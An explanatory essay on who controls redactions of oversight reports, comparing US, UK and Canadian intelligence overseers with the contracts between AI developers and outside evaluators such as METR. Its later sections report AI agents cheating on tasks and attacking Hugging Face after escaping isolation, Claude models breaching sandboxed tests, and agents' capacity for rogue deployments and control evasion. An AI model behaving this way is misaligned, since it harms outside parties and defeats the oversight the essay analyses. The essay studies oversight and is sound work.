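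If the inspector general doesn't find the complaint credible, the employee can still contact the committees. But the employee must first send the Director a statement of the complaint, through the inspector general, and then get and follow the Director's instructions for contacting the committees securely. The law sets no deadline for those instructions, and nobody can challenge in court what the Director does under this procedure.

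The office of Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, had a part in deciding how and when Congress could read a whistleblower's complaint about her. The employee complained in May 2025, and leading members of Congress saw the complaint in early February 2026, more than eight months later. That month the whistleblower's lawyer publicly accused Gabbard's office of holding it up by failing to provide instructions for delivering it to Congress. Her office denied obstructing the complaint, and its secrecy may have made a safe delivery difficult to arrange. The delay does not show that the allegations were true, and the inspector general's office had found at least one of them not credible.

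The law partly addresses this problem at the CIA. If a complaint puts the CIA Director in a conflict of interest, the Director can return it to the inspector general, who sends it to the Director of National Intelligence. The law has no equivalent for complaints about the Director of National Intelligence, who would have to forward a credible one personally.

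## Giving the final decision to someone other than the agency

An agency that reviews a report about itself has little reason to hurry or drop a doubtful cut. In the United States, Britain and Canada, someone else can make the final decision or review the agency's. The arrangements differ in who decides, how long that person may take, whether the public must learn that something is missing, and whether the overseer may say it disagrees. The table covers the first three.

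| Arrangement | Who has the last word | Time limit | What the public must learn about withheld text |
|---|---|---|---|
| US appeals panel | The panel, unless the President overrules it | None for the panel | The panel's decision |
| US declassification board | The President | None | Nothing |
| US courts, under freedom of information law | Judges | 20 working days for the agency's first answer, none for the courts | How much the agency removed, and under which exemption |
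| US Senate bill of 2004, as introduced | The President | 60 days from the proposed board's recommendation | The President's reasons for rejecting it |
| UK law of 2013 | The Prime Minister | None | Whether the Prime Minister excluded anything |
| Canadian law of 2017 | The Prime Minister | 30 sitting days to present the report to Parliament | The extent of the revisions and the reasons for them |

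None of them expressly gives an overseer the right to print its disagreement next to a cut. An overseer can usually say that it disagrees, as Grassley and Johnson did over the Page footnotes, but it cannot reveal the text that would show whether it is right.

### The appeals panel

The Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP) dates from 1995. Its members represent the Departments of State, Defense and Justice, the National Archives, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Advisor. The CIA may add a voting member when the panel considers CIA information, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's (ISOO) *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025). The agency whose secret is in dispute may therefore have a vote, but it cannot decide the outcome alone. Under federal regulations (eCFR), a majority of the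 members present can reverse an agency's decision. The agency's head then has 60 days to ask the President to overrule the panel, and otherwise the decision binds the whole government.

This panel hears classification challenges from people with authorised access to a document. Members of the public can ask an agency for a "mandatory declassification review" of particular records. Under the appeal procedures that ISOO (2026) issued in August, they can go to the panel if the agency gives a final refusal, fails to answer an internal appeal within 180 days, or makes no initial decision within a year.

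Neither route suits an overseer with a draft to publish. If the agency ignores a request, the requester must wait a year before appealing, about four times as long as reviewers held Horowitz's draft on the Page surveillance. Insiders seldom use the route open to them. The panel decided one such challenge in the 2024 fiscal year, from someone at the NSA. It upheld the classification but told the NSA to mark more precisely which portions were secret.

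In practice the panel mostly serves historians. LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024) counted 1,195 pending appeals from the public. One retired Air Force officer had filed 424 of them, and a historian at the National Security Archive, a private research group, had filed 269. Appeals routinely take more than a decade, which is too long for most journalists.

Some of these appeals concern overseers' own papers. ISOO's *9/11 Commission Records Declassified by the ISCAP* (2021) describes a 2012 appeal over 26 documents created by the 9/11 Commission, the national inquiry into the September 11 attacks, which closed in 2004. The panel decided the appeal in November 2020, and the documents were declassified the following January. Florida Bulldog's *Appeal to Interagency Classification Appeals Panel ISCAP* (2014) sought the withheld section of Congress's earlier inquiry into the attacks. It cited Bob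 Graham and Richard Shelby, who had both helped to lead that inquiry and thought 95 percent of the section was safe to publish. Graham, who had failed to persuade his own committee eleven years earlier, added a letter supporting the request to the executive branch.

The panel's backlog grew from 221 appeals in 2010 to 1,286 in 2019, according to ISCAP (2019). In the 2024 fiscal year the panel decided 14 appeals, closed another 44 because they were ineligible or the appellant had withdrawn, and received 34 new ones, a net reduction of 24. About 1,200 were still waiting, and clearing them at that rate would take about fifty years.

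The Information Security Oversight Office reported in August 2026 that more than half of the backlog exists because agencies missed their deadlines. The panel's new procedures let it send such cases back to the agency, which has already failed to decide within a year and now gets another year, plus 30 days for the paperwork. If the agency misses that deadline too, the information stays secret. This resembles the weaker rule in the earlier worked example, where the agency has a deadline but loses nothing by missing it.

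The new procedures may do more for future cases. LLRX complained that agencies largely failed to treat the panel's rulings as precedents and that the panel published no real explanation of its reasoning. Agencies must now update their classification guides to reflect each ruling, and the panel's staff will ask them to confirm that they have. If agencies comply, an overseer could benefit from a ruling that someone else won years earlier.

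### The independent board that senators proposed

After the CIA cut parts of the Senate's 2004 report on Iraq, Senators Ron Wyden, Trent Lott, Bob Graham and Olympia Snowe proposed a quicker way to settle such disputes. Wyden introduced their bill on 15 July 2004. He told the Senate that only executive branch employees could use the existing panel. That was true of classification challenges, but he overlooked the public's right to ask for mandatory review.

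The text in the Congressional Record (2004) would have created a board of three people who knew the classification system. The President would have chosen one, and party leaders in the Senate and House would have jointly recommended the other two, all subject to Senate confirmation. The board would have had access to every document classified on national security grounds. It could have taken up cases on its own initiative. It would also have had to review any case sent by an agency head or inspector general with authorised access to the document, or by the chairman or senior minority member of any of six congressional committees.

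The bill covered "existing or proposed" classifications, so an inspector general or a committee could have gone to the board before publishing a report. The board would have made a recommendation to the President. He could have accepted it or, within 60 days, sent Congress an unclassified justification for refusing and had it posted on the board's website.

The President could still refuse under the bill, so it was not an override. It also set no fixed deadline for the board to review a disputed passage, requiring only that the board act in a "timely manner". But a President who backed an agency's weak objection would have had to defend it in public under his own name, which nobody has to do when an agency and an overseer settle a dispute in private.

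*Secrecy Versus Openness* (Relyea, 2004) describes how the proposal lost most of this in Congress. Wyden offered it in September as an amendment to the Senate's intelligence reform bill. Susan Collins, the bill's floor manager, reported that the administration had "grave reservations". Wyden offered a revised version two days after the first. It gave the work to an existing body, the Public Interest Declassification Board, and let only the leaders of the congressional committees ask for a review. It left out inspectors general. The President still had to justify a refusal to Congress in writing within 60 days.

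The Senate passed the reform bill, including this amendment, by 96 votes to 2. Negotiators from the two chambers then removed the President's duty to justify a refusal. They also wrote that the board "shall" conduct a review if the President requested it, and let him decide whether the committee that had asked for the review would learn the result.

Two years later the board's chairman, L. Britt Snider, told Wyden that the board could not start such a review unless the President asked. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists said that on this reading the board was "a White House puppet" (Waterman, 2006, *Secrecy board called 'toothless'*).

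Congress has partly fixed this. Since 2007 the board has been able to review records at a committee's request without waiting for the President, and it must send its recommendations to the committee's leaders as well as to him. Since 2010 individual members of the relevant committee have also been able to request reviews. But under the U.S. Code, agency heads keep their power to classify and can deny the board access to records, usually with a written explanation. The President does not have to follow a recommendation or explain why he rejected it.

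The board has nine members, five chosen by the President and four by congressional leaders. It relies on persuasion, which can be slow. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) repeats the board's call to release two sets of records that the 9/11 Commission had wanted made public. One is a 7,000-word summary of what the President's daily intelligence briefings had contained about al-Qaeda, and the other is a set of seventeen interview transcripts. Members of both chambers had also asked the board to review particular records, and it expected to send its recommendations to the President during 2026.

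Congress can act more forcefully by passing a law that orders a review and release, as the Congressional Research Service notes. The 2007 law that strengthened the board also gave the CIA 30 days to publish a summary of its inspector general's report on the agency's performance before the September 11 attacks. The inspector general had finished the report in 2005. The summary came out 18 days after the President signed the law, and the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, made clear he would not have chosen to release it. Although the CIA could no longer delay the summary, it still decided what to black out.

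### What judges can order

People who request records under the Freedom of Information Act do not have to give a reason. If the agency refuses, they can sue, and the agency must prove that one of nine exemptions applies, such as the one for properly classified information. A judge may read the documents privately and decide independently whether the exemption applies, and the agency must obey the ruling unless it wins an appeal. In law, this is the strongest power over an agency's cuts that any American outside the executive branch can invoke alone.

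The Act covers inspectors general and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, but not Congress. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit rejected the ACLU's request for the full Senate report on CIA detention, when only the summary was public. Several agencies held copies, but the court decided that the Senate committee had never given up control of the report, so it remained a congressional record. A committee's report can therefore be harder to obtain through the courts than an inspector general's.

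Judges also tend to accept an agency's sworn explanation of why a release would be dangerous. In one of the best-known exceptions, in April 2014, the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ordered the release of much of a Justice Department memo on the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen, in a drone strike in Yemen. The court ruled this way mainly because officials had already described the legal reasoning in public, so the judges did not have to find that the government had misjudged the danger of disclosing information that was still secret. The memo came out that June, about two and a half years after The New York Times sued.

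Lawsuits more often work indirectly, by making an agency review its redactions again, as happened with the inspectors general's report on President Bush's surveillance programme. An overseer that needs to publish before a vote cannot wait for a court order or a new review.

### The British Prime Minister's exclusions

The Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament oversees Britain's intelligence agencies. Before 2013 it reported only to the Prime Minister, according to the official notes to the *Justice and Security Act 2013* (2013). It now reports to Parliament, but section 3 of the Act, *Reports of the ISC*, requires it to send each report to the Prime Minister first. The Prime Minister must consult the Committee, and can then make it exclude anything he or she considers "prejudicial to the continued discharge of the functions" of the agencies. The Committee cannot vote to override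 this, and the section sets no deadline.

By law, a report to Parliament from the Intelligence and Security Committee of Parliament must state whether the Prime Minister has excluded anything. A single sentence would satisfy this duty, but the Committee chooses to do more. Its *Annual Report 2013-2014* (2014) explains that agencies must show how a passage would cause damage before the Committee agrees to redact it, and that the Committee leaves the gaps visible. British readers can see where a passage is missing, which substitute wording would hide. The published text is otherwise the same as the classified one. The Committee also sends a few reports to the Prime Minister alone.

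The Committee's report on Russia shows that marking where text has been removed does little to prevent delay. The Committee spent months agreeing redactions with the agencies before sending the report to Prime Minister Boris Johnson on 17 October 2019. He had not cleared it when Parliament dissolved on 6 November for a general election. The government said that such checks usually took several weeks, but Dominic Grieve, the Committee's chairman, objected that the agencies had already approved the text. The report, which dealt partly with Russian interference in British politics, was still unpublished when people voted on 12 December.

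Johnson cleared the report the day after the election. But the Committee had ceased to exist when Parliament dissolved, and only a new one could publish it. The new members did not take office until July 2020. They published the report on 21 July, 278 days after the old Committee delivered it, with asterisks marking the redactions.

More than seven of those nine months came after Johnson had approved the text. A deadline for his review would have prevented only the first part of the delay, although that was the part that mattered to voters. The rest came from the slow appointment of a new Committee, whose members the Prime Minister nominates before Parliament votes on them. The vacancies on the American Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had a similar effect. There is no proof that Johnson left the Committee empty to hold back the report.

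The Committee has since objected to depending on the government for staff and money. In 2025 it complained publicly that it had too few staff and that they belonged to the Cabinet Office, whose intelligence work it examines. It wanted its office moved out of that department. An overseer with too few people to write its reports may publish late even if it wins every argument over redactions.

### Canada's revised versions

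Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians also sends its reports to the Prime Minister first. Under the 2017 law that created the committee, the Prime Minister may, after consulting its chair, direct it to submit a revised version that leaves out legally privileged information or information whose disclosure would harm national security, national defence or international relations.

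The public version must be labeled as revised, and it must indicate how much was changed and why. This is more than British law requires. The committee marks simple deletions with asterisks and puts summaries that replace a passage in brackets, so readers can tell which sentences were written during the review.

The law also gives the Prime Minister 30 sitting days to present a report to Parliament. Days when Parliament is not sitting don't count, which is a serious weakness because an election can delay a report for months. The committee submitted its 2019 annual report in August 2019, shortly before an election, and Parliament received it in March 2020.

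A later report was published faster, but it shows a limit of marking what was removed. In March 2024 the committee gave the Prime Minister a report on foreign interference, and the revised version came out on 3 June. It alleged that some parliamentarians had knowingly helped foreign states, without naming them. Opposition leaders with security clearance then read the full text and gave the public conflicting accounts of how serious its findings were. Readers knew that names were missing and roughly why, but they could not tell which leader to believe.

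Omitting the names in June may also have kept people from being ruined on weak evidence. A public inquiry reported in January 2025 that it had found no evidence of traitors in Parliament, and that some of the committee's findings were more definite than the intelligence justified.

### Whether another decider would know enough

Agencies can reasonably object that someone else would know less about the danger of a disclosure. An outsider who recognised this might also defer to the agency every time, so the extra step would change nothing. The appeals panel's record is the best test of both worries. The figures below come from ISCAP's *Federal Panel Releases Communiqué For 2002* (2003), its 2019 presentation and the 2024 annual report.

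| Year | Documents decided | Released in full | Released in part | Agency upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 101 | 11 | 56 | 34 |
| Fiscal 2018 | 145 | 55 | 57 | 33 |
| Fiscal 2019 | 88 | 22 | 25 | 41 |
| Fiscal 2024 | 33 | 20 | 6 | 7 |

Over the longer period from 1996 to 2015, the panel released more text from about three-quarters of the documents it reviewed (over 1,800 of roughly 2,400), according to Unredacted's *Is ISCAP a Victim of Its Success* (2017). The Federation of American Scientists pointed out that each reversal overruled one of the panel's own member agencies. Officials from other departments evidently do not defer to a colleague just because the colleague's agency wrote the document.

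The panel's members are also well informed, because they handle secrets themselves and the agency supplies the records and can explain its objections. When President George W. Bush revised the classification order in 2003, he let the CIA's director reject the panel's decisions on intelligence sources and methods, though the President could overrule the director. Obama's 2009 order removed that exception, so the present rules let officials outside the agency judge even these secrets.

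But the documents were mostly decades old, and appellants presumably chose ones they thought the agency had withheld too cautiously. The three-quarters reversal rate therefore does not mean that three-quarters of the cuts in a new oversight report would be overturned. The panel might also be less firm about a recent report that embarrassed the President, for whom nearly all of its members work.

The board that reviewed records of President Kennedy's assassination is better evidence about outsiders. Congress created it in 1992 with five members, all private citizens who received security clearances. Its decisions to release executive branch records stood unless the President personally intervened. By the end of 2003, the National Archives estimated that 98 to 99 percent of the collection was at least partly open. The members had a staff, several years and access to the files, and the assassination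 was thirty years in the past. An expert reviewing a live surveillance programme in 60 days would have a much harder job.

Judges are more likely to defer to the agency, because they see one case at a time and often have only the agency's account of the danger. A Prime Minister is better informed, but most of the information comes from the agencies, and publication may embarrass the government as well as the agency. The British Committee used to report that nobody had removed material without its consent. That could mean that Prime Ministers rarely insisted on a bad cut, or that the Committee gave in before they needed to insist.

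Delay has limited the appeals panel's usefulness more than deference or lack of knowledge has, and the agencies cause much of that delay. According to LLRX, the panel was waiting in 2024 for agencies to send the records in 400 appeals, most of them begun before 2018. The August 2026 procedures require agencies to send what the panel needs within 60 days, or to explain the omission and say when the material will come, but set no penalty for an agency that does neither.

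## What AI developers could cut from outside evaluators' reports

When an AI developer and an outside evaluator disagree about what the public may read, the outcome depends mainly on the contract they signed. There is no appeals panel or Prime Minister to decide between them. AI companies have no equivalent of the President's classification order, and their contracts often let them withhold anything they have not already made public, even if releasing it would do no damage.

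The best-documented contracts are those of METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. It tests how well AI systems can carry out substantial tasks on their own, including dangerous ones such as cyberattacks, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have taken part in its pilot risk assessments, according to METR. Donations fund the organisation. It accepts no payment from the companies for its work, NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports, but it accepts free use of their models. METR therefore has no fee to lose by criticising a company, but it could lose the access it needs for most of this work.

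METR's *Featured Research* page lists at least eleven reports on work with AI companies between August 2025 and September 2026. The table compares the terms of five of these reports and one from November 2026.

| Published | Subject | What the company could do to METR's text | What METR told readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | OpenAI's GPT-5 | Review and approve all of it | OpenAI had reviewed it |
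| October 2025 | Anthropic's pilot risk report | Review it for confidential information | Anthropic changed nothing |
| May 2026 | AI agents used inside four companies | Redact the company's own non-public information | No unmentioned redaction was important to the conclusions |
| June 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Review and approve all of it | OpenAI had required approval |
| August 2026 | The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | Redact non-public information, except the general scope and terms | No unmentioned redaction was important to the conclusions |
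| November 2026 | The speed of AI research at Anthropic | Redact any non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### GPT-5 and approval of the whole report

OpenAI let METR test GPT-5 before releasing it in August 2025. METR used AI to review the model's chain of thought, the text a model generates while working through a task. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped to establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming, and revealed that the model had cheated many times. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions about a model's training and abilities that METR asks developers to confirm because it cannot easily test them itself.

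The November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max carries the same "note on independence" as the GPT-5 report. In it, METR explains that it worked under a standard nondisclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff "required review and approval of this post". A company with this power can hold up a report because it dislikes a conclusion, even if the report contains no secrets. This is more of a worry when communications staff are involved, because they look after the company's reputation.

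OpenAI does not seem to have used the power in that way. In a LessWrong comment, Lucas Sato of METR said the cuts to the GPT-5 report removed details and specific language from the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had sent OpenAI on 1 August. He wrote that none of the cuts affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought such a review was reasonable for a report that was "not intended as a robust formal oversight artifact".

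The checklist is probably the most important of the three. METR relied on OpenAI's answers for matters it could not check, and an answer's exact wording can affect how strongly it supports a conclusion. For example, "we did not do this" is stronger than "we are not aware of having done this". Readers knew that the answers had made METR more confident, but they could not judge whether the answers justified that confidence.

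### Anthropic's pilot risk report

In the next engagement, METR wrote a review of a report in which Anthropic argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. Anthropic could redact its own report, and it could also check METR's review before publication.

METR started its official review on 20 August 2025, when Anthropic gave a small METR team the full report with the proposed cuts and replacement text. The team could therefore see exactly what readers would lose. Anthropic asked it to comment publicly on the cuts, using four criteria that METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out:

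1. What kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
2. Did METR agree with the reasons that Anthropic gave publicly?
3. Did the cuts strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
4. Did any of the removed material bear on METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

METR found the cuts relatively small, and the text showed where each one was made. The removed material covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how its models differ from one generation to the next, and the state of its internal research. Anthropic said it wanted to prevent misuse and protect commercially sensitive information, and METR agreed that everything removed fell into one of those two categories.

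METR recommended one change, which was for Anthropic to summarise information it had redacted about how much more capable Opus 4 was than an earlier model, and about the differences between Opus 4 and 4.1. METR considered this information important to its own view of the risk. The final report described the kind of information METR had received but left out the figures, and METR accepted that as appropriate.

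Few of the public overseers described earlier have criteria like these four. Inspectors general can complain about cuts, but agencies do not normally invite them to publish an assessment of whether the cuts were fair. However, the arrangement depended on Anthropic's willingness to ask METR for such an assessment, and METR could comment only in ways that did not reveal confidential information.

Under its nondisclosure agreement with Anthropic, METR had to submit its own review to publication review, a developer's contractual right to read an evaluator's report before release and remove confidential information. Anthropic changed nothing, and METR said the process had not changed its conclusions or tone. METR thought the check was reasonable, given how sensitive the shared material was. It understood that Anthropic would look only for leaks and would not approve conclusions about risk, but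 it described that understanding as informal. In a serious dispute, the written agreement might have given METR less protection than the informal understanding did.

### Answers that METR could not publish

Anthropic also completed an assurance checklist, but METR could publish only the questions. The answers might matter, because Anthropic's first reply to one question may have been wrong. It said it had put a negligible amount of training pressure on the models' chain of thought. Developers worry about such pressure because a model penalised for writing down a bad plan may learn to leave the plan out of its visible reasoning while still following it. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

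This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, because a large company may not know exactly what happened during training until someone asks. METR tried to test the other answers by interviewing employees who had not seen them, but it had interviewed only one by the time it published. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies in that interview. Readers learned how one answer had changed, but for most of the others they had to rely on METR's judgement and one employee's memory.

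The repeated drafts also kept some criticism out of METR's published review. An earlier version raised 17 minor and 6 significant issues. Anthropic addressed many of them, and the published version raised 9 minor and 3 significant issues, some of them new. This process is much like an accuracy review, and it improved Anthropic's report. But the earlier version would have told readers more about how well Anthropic assesses risk without outside help.

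METR later avoided this problem by publishing two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, one of the version it received on 11 February and one of the version it received on 3 March (METR, 2026). It recommended the review of the February version because that was the report as Anthropic had originally submitted it.

It did the same with the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI automating research. METR (2026) concluded that this part did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low, because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. METR needed Anthropic's goodwill but published this criticism anyway, and Anthropic gave it more access later in the year.

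METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) notes that Anthropic asked for no comment on any specific redactions in that report. But the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal tests and monitoring. A report may have few visible gaps because its writers left sensitive material out from the start, as an inspector general who expects a dispute might.

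### Four companies and the right to leave silently

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them very hard to stop.

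The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) calls this "a meaningful improvement over previous arrangements". METR sent them a draft a week before publication for information only, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. The companies could still redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves.

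The companies also had a right of silent exit, meaning they could withdraw without the public being told. METR wrote each company a private report, and the company then decided which non-public information METR could use. A company could withdraw at any point before giving that permission, even after reading METR's private findings about it.

Nothing suggests that any company left, but readers know only that four finished and cannot find out whether others started. Suppose six companies had joined and the two with the weakest safeguards had left after reading their private reports. The public report would have made the industry look safer than it was, even if every sentence about the remaining four was accurate. Later declassification could not correct that impression, because there would be no redacted passage to restore. METR let companies leave so that they would be more willing to take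 part, and without that option there might have been no report on any of them.

In a redaction summary statement at the top of the report, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where the report explicitly noted it. METR acknowledged that this was a subjective judgement. The companies had removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR had not marked those cuts because it did not consider them important enough.

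The statement covers only the conclusions that METR drew. A reader with a different question may need a fact that those conclusions don't depend on. For example, the number of times one company's agents had evaded its controls might barely affect a judgement about the whole industry, but it would matter to that company's customers.

METR said that its relationships with the companies had affected the design of the process, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions. It had set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, left out some unflattering claims that were neither "solidly defensible" nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' safety or capabilities.

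Leaving out the unflattering claims did limited harm if METR applied that test carefully, since a good editor might cut a weak and marginal claim from any report. The missing comparisons probably harmed readers more. A customer, investor or regulator could reasonably want to know which of the four companies had the weakest controls. A commenter on METR's post judged the whole arrangement more harshly, writing that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation."

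The better terms did not become standard. On 26 June, less than six weeks after the four-company report, METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under the older arrangement. OpenAI had given METR two versions of the model, raw chains of thought and updated answers to METR's questionnaire, but OpenAI's communications and legal team again had to approve the post.

### The Hugging Face investigation

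In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood found that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another when they were supposed to be isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

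According to The Decoder, METR had recently said that independent researchers should lead investigations of serious incidents, or at least review them in depth. The researchers would need broad access to run the models and analyse their training data, so that they could trace the behaviour back to its causes in training.

The actual inquiry was narrower. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives its terms:

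- OpenAI set the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the records that the investigators read were from 7 July or later.
- They answered seven specific questions. Earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, and the company's investigation and planned remedies were outside the scope.
- They spent six days on OpenAI's premises.
- METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

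The six days were spread over three visits, and only the first had been planned. After METR raised questions in its first private report about how OpenAI had put together the data, the company invited the investigators back to clarify them and run more experiments. When METR noted in a second report that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited them again and supplied a fuller set. By the end, they had more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' work and over 70,000 messages and files. This counts in OpenAI's favour, and it suggests that an evaluator can sometimes get more access by writing down what is missing while the company still has time to provide it.

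OpenAI had agreed at the outset that METR could describe the general scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than a hundred raw extracts from the agents' chains of thought, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed some figures and part of a name that one agent had given itself.

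These cuts are easy to see, and the paraphrases may well be accurate, but the report is harder to check without the exact words, which can matter when judging what an agent was trying to do. METR was sometimes unsure what part of an extract meant, and said so in the paraphrase. Other researchers could have offered a different reading if they had seen the original words.

OpenAI also gave METR feedback on matters other than confidentiality, and METR made "corrections and edits to structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone" in response. РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки* later reported that OpenAI had changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, but by METR's account METR made the changes. The difference matters because METR could presumably have refused an edit that did not concern confidential information. Outsiders would need to see the earlier drafts to know whether the edits made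 the report clearer or gentler.

METR defended its choices in a footnote, saying it wanted to keep good working relationships and avoid discouraging companies from sharing information about serious incidents. While drafting and negotiating, its staff were "consciously aware" that they might make developers less willing to invite outsiders in future, and this affected their decisions. METR still stood by its substantive claims. It praised OpenAI for opening a live investigation to outsiders and called the exercise an excellent precedent.

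This is a reasonable defence of a voluntary inquiry, because OpenAI did not have to let anyone in and METR published findings that embarrassed it. But the same argument would apply to every future incident, since there will always be another company to encourage, and an evaluator that softens its tone to get invited back will have a reason to do so again.

### Senator Blumenthal's questions

Criticism soon focused on what the investigators had been able to examine. In a letter of 9 September to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms, allowed data from only one week and limited other access. The official scope was 18 days, but most of the data METR used came from about one week. METR had already published these limits in its report.

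Blumenthal had another reason to ask about the dates. After METR's report, other researchers found that agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had made nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website over several weeks. The researchers suggested that OpenAI had known about the site by June. If they were right, related activity had taken place outside the period that OpenAI chose for METR.

He asked whether OpenAI had restricted the investigators' information, why it had given them so little time, and whether it had refused any of their requests. He also asked whether they had received data about the German site and complete logs of the operation. He requested answers by 24 September and argued in the letter for his bill, which would make independent audits compulsory.

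METR's redaction summary statement covered what OpenAI had removed from the report. Even if entirely accurate, it could not cover records that the investigators never saw, so a company that sets a narrow scope for an investigation may have little need to redact anything. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board had a similar problem when the NSA did not provide its earlier legal analyses of XKEYSCORE.

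The dates may have been narrow for an innocent reason, since widening the scope by several weeks could have delayed the report considerably. METR worked while OpenAI's own inquiry was still going on, and a few investigators already had so much material that they had to delegate much of the reading to unreliable AI agents. But METR explains that OpenAI defined the dates, which leaves it unclear whether practicality was the reason.

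### Negotiations over who controls publication

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing evaluators inside AI companies and wrote that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence".

But Reuters, citing two unnamed people who knew about the talks, reported in October that both companies had privately sought strict editorial control over evaluators' publications as recently as 5 October. According to its account in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, the companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take trade secrets to rivals. They had discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator placed at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a ban could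 make it harder for an organisation like METR to compare risks across the industry.

Both companies disputed the description. Anthropic said it was not accurate for all its discussions, and that the evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, however, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. This matches the terms of the Hugging Face inquiry, but OpenAI had required approval for the GPT-5.6 Sol post in June.

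РБК-Україна reported that more than 200 outside researchers had signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models, and protection for evaluators against retaliation by AI companies.

By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible, and a week later it announced new terms. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers:

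| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve the report |
| Second | More information | No approval, but Anthropic may redact, and the evaluator may challenge redactions publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. Six of its staff received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic said that it could not veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, and could require only narrowly defined redactions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture as examples of what Anthropic may redact. METR may publicly disagree with a cut, as long as it does not reveal what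 was cut. None of the public arrangements in the previous section expressly gave an overseer that right.

### SecureBio's weaker terms

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in Anthropic's first tier. It published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and then began reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights once the review was finished.

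The case for checking a report before release is unusually strong in biology, because a careless sentence about a biological weapon could help someone make one. But Anthropic could deal with that danger by removing the sentence, without a right to approve the whole report. SecureBio's staff are also likely to recognise dangerous biological information at least as well as most of Anthropic's reviewers.

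The prospect of promotion also puts pressure on SecureBio, because Anthropic will decide whether to move it up a tier after seeing how it behaves as a reviewer. A cautious company might sensibly want to watch for leaks before sharing more, but SecureBio might still worry that a harsh review would count against it, even if nobody at Anthropic intended that.

Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, is also joining as an evaluator. When Anthropic named it in September, the two companies had not yet settled what Faculty could see and how it would report its findings.

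### METR's inquiry into Anthropic's own incidents

Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems on four occasions during cybersecurity tests that were supposed to be cut off from the internet. Anthropic first disclosed three of these. It found records of the fourth in August while collecting material to share with METR, so preparing for the outside inquiry made the company's own account more complete before the inquiry began.

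The terms Anthropic (2026) announced in September are considerably broader than those for the Hugging Face inquiry. METR may read records from outside the period of the incidents, and employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic said it intended to give METR as much time as METR thought necessary.

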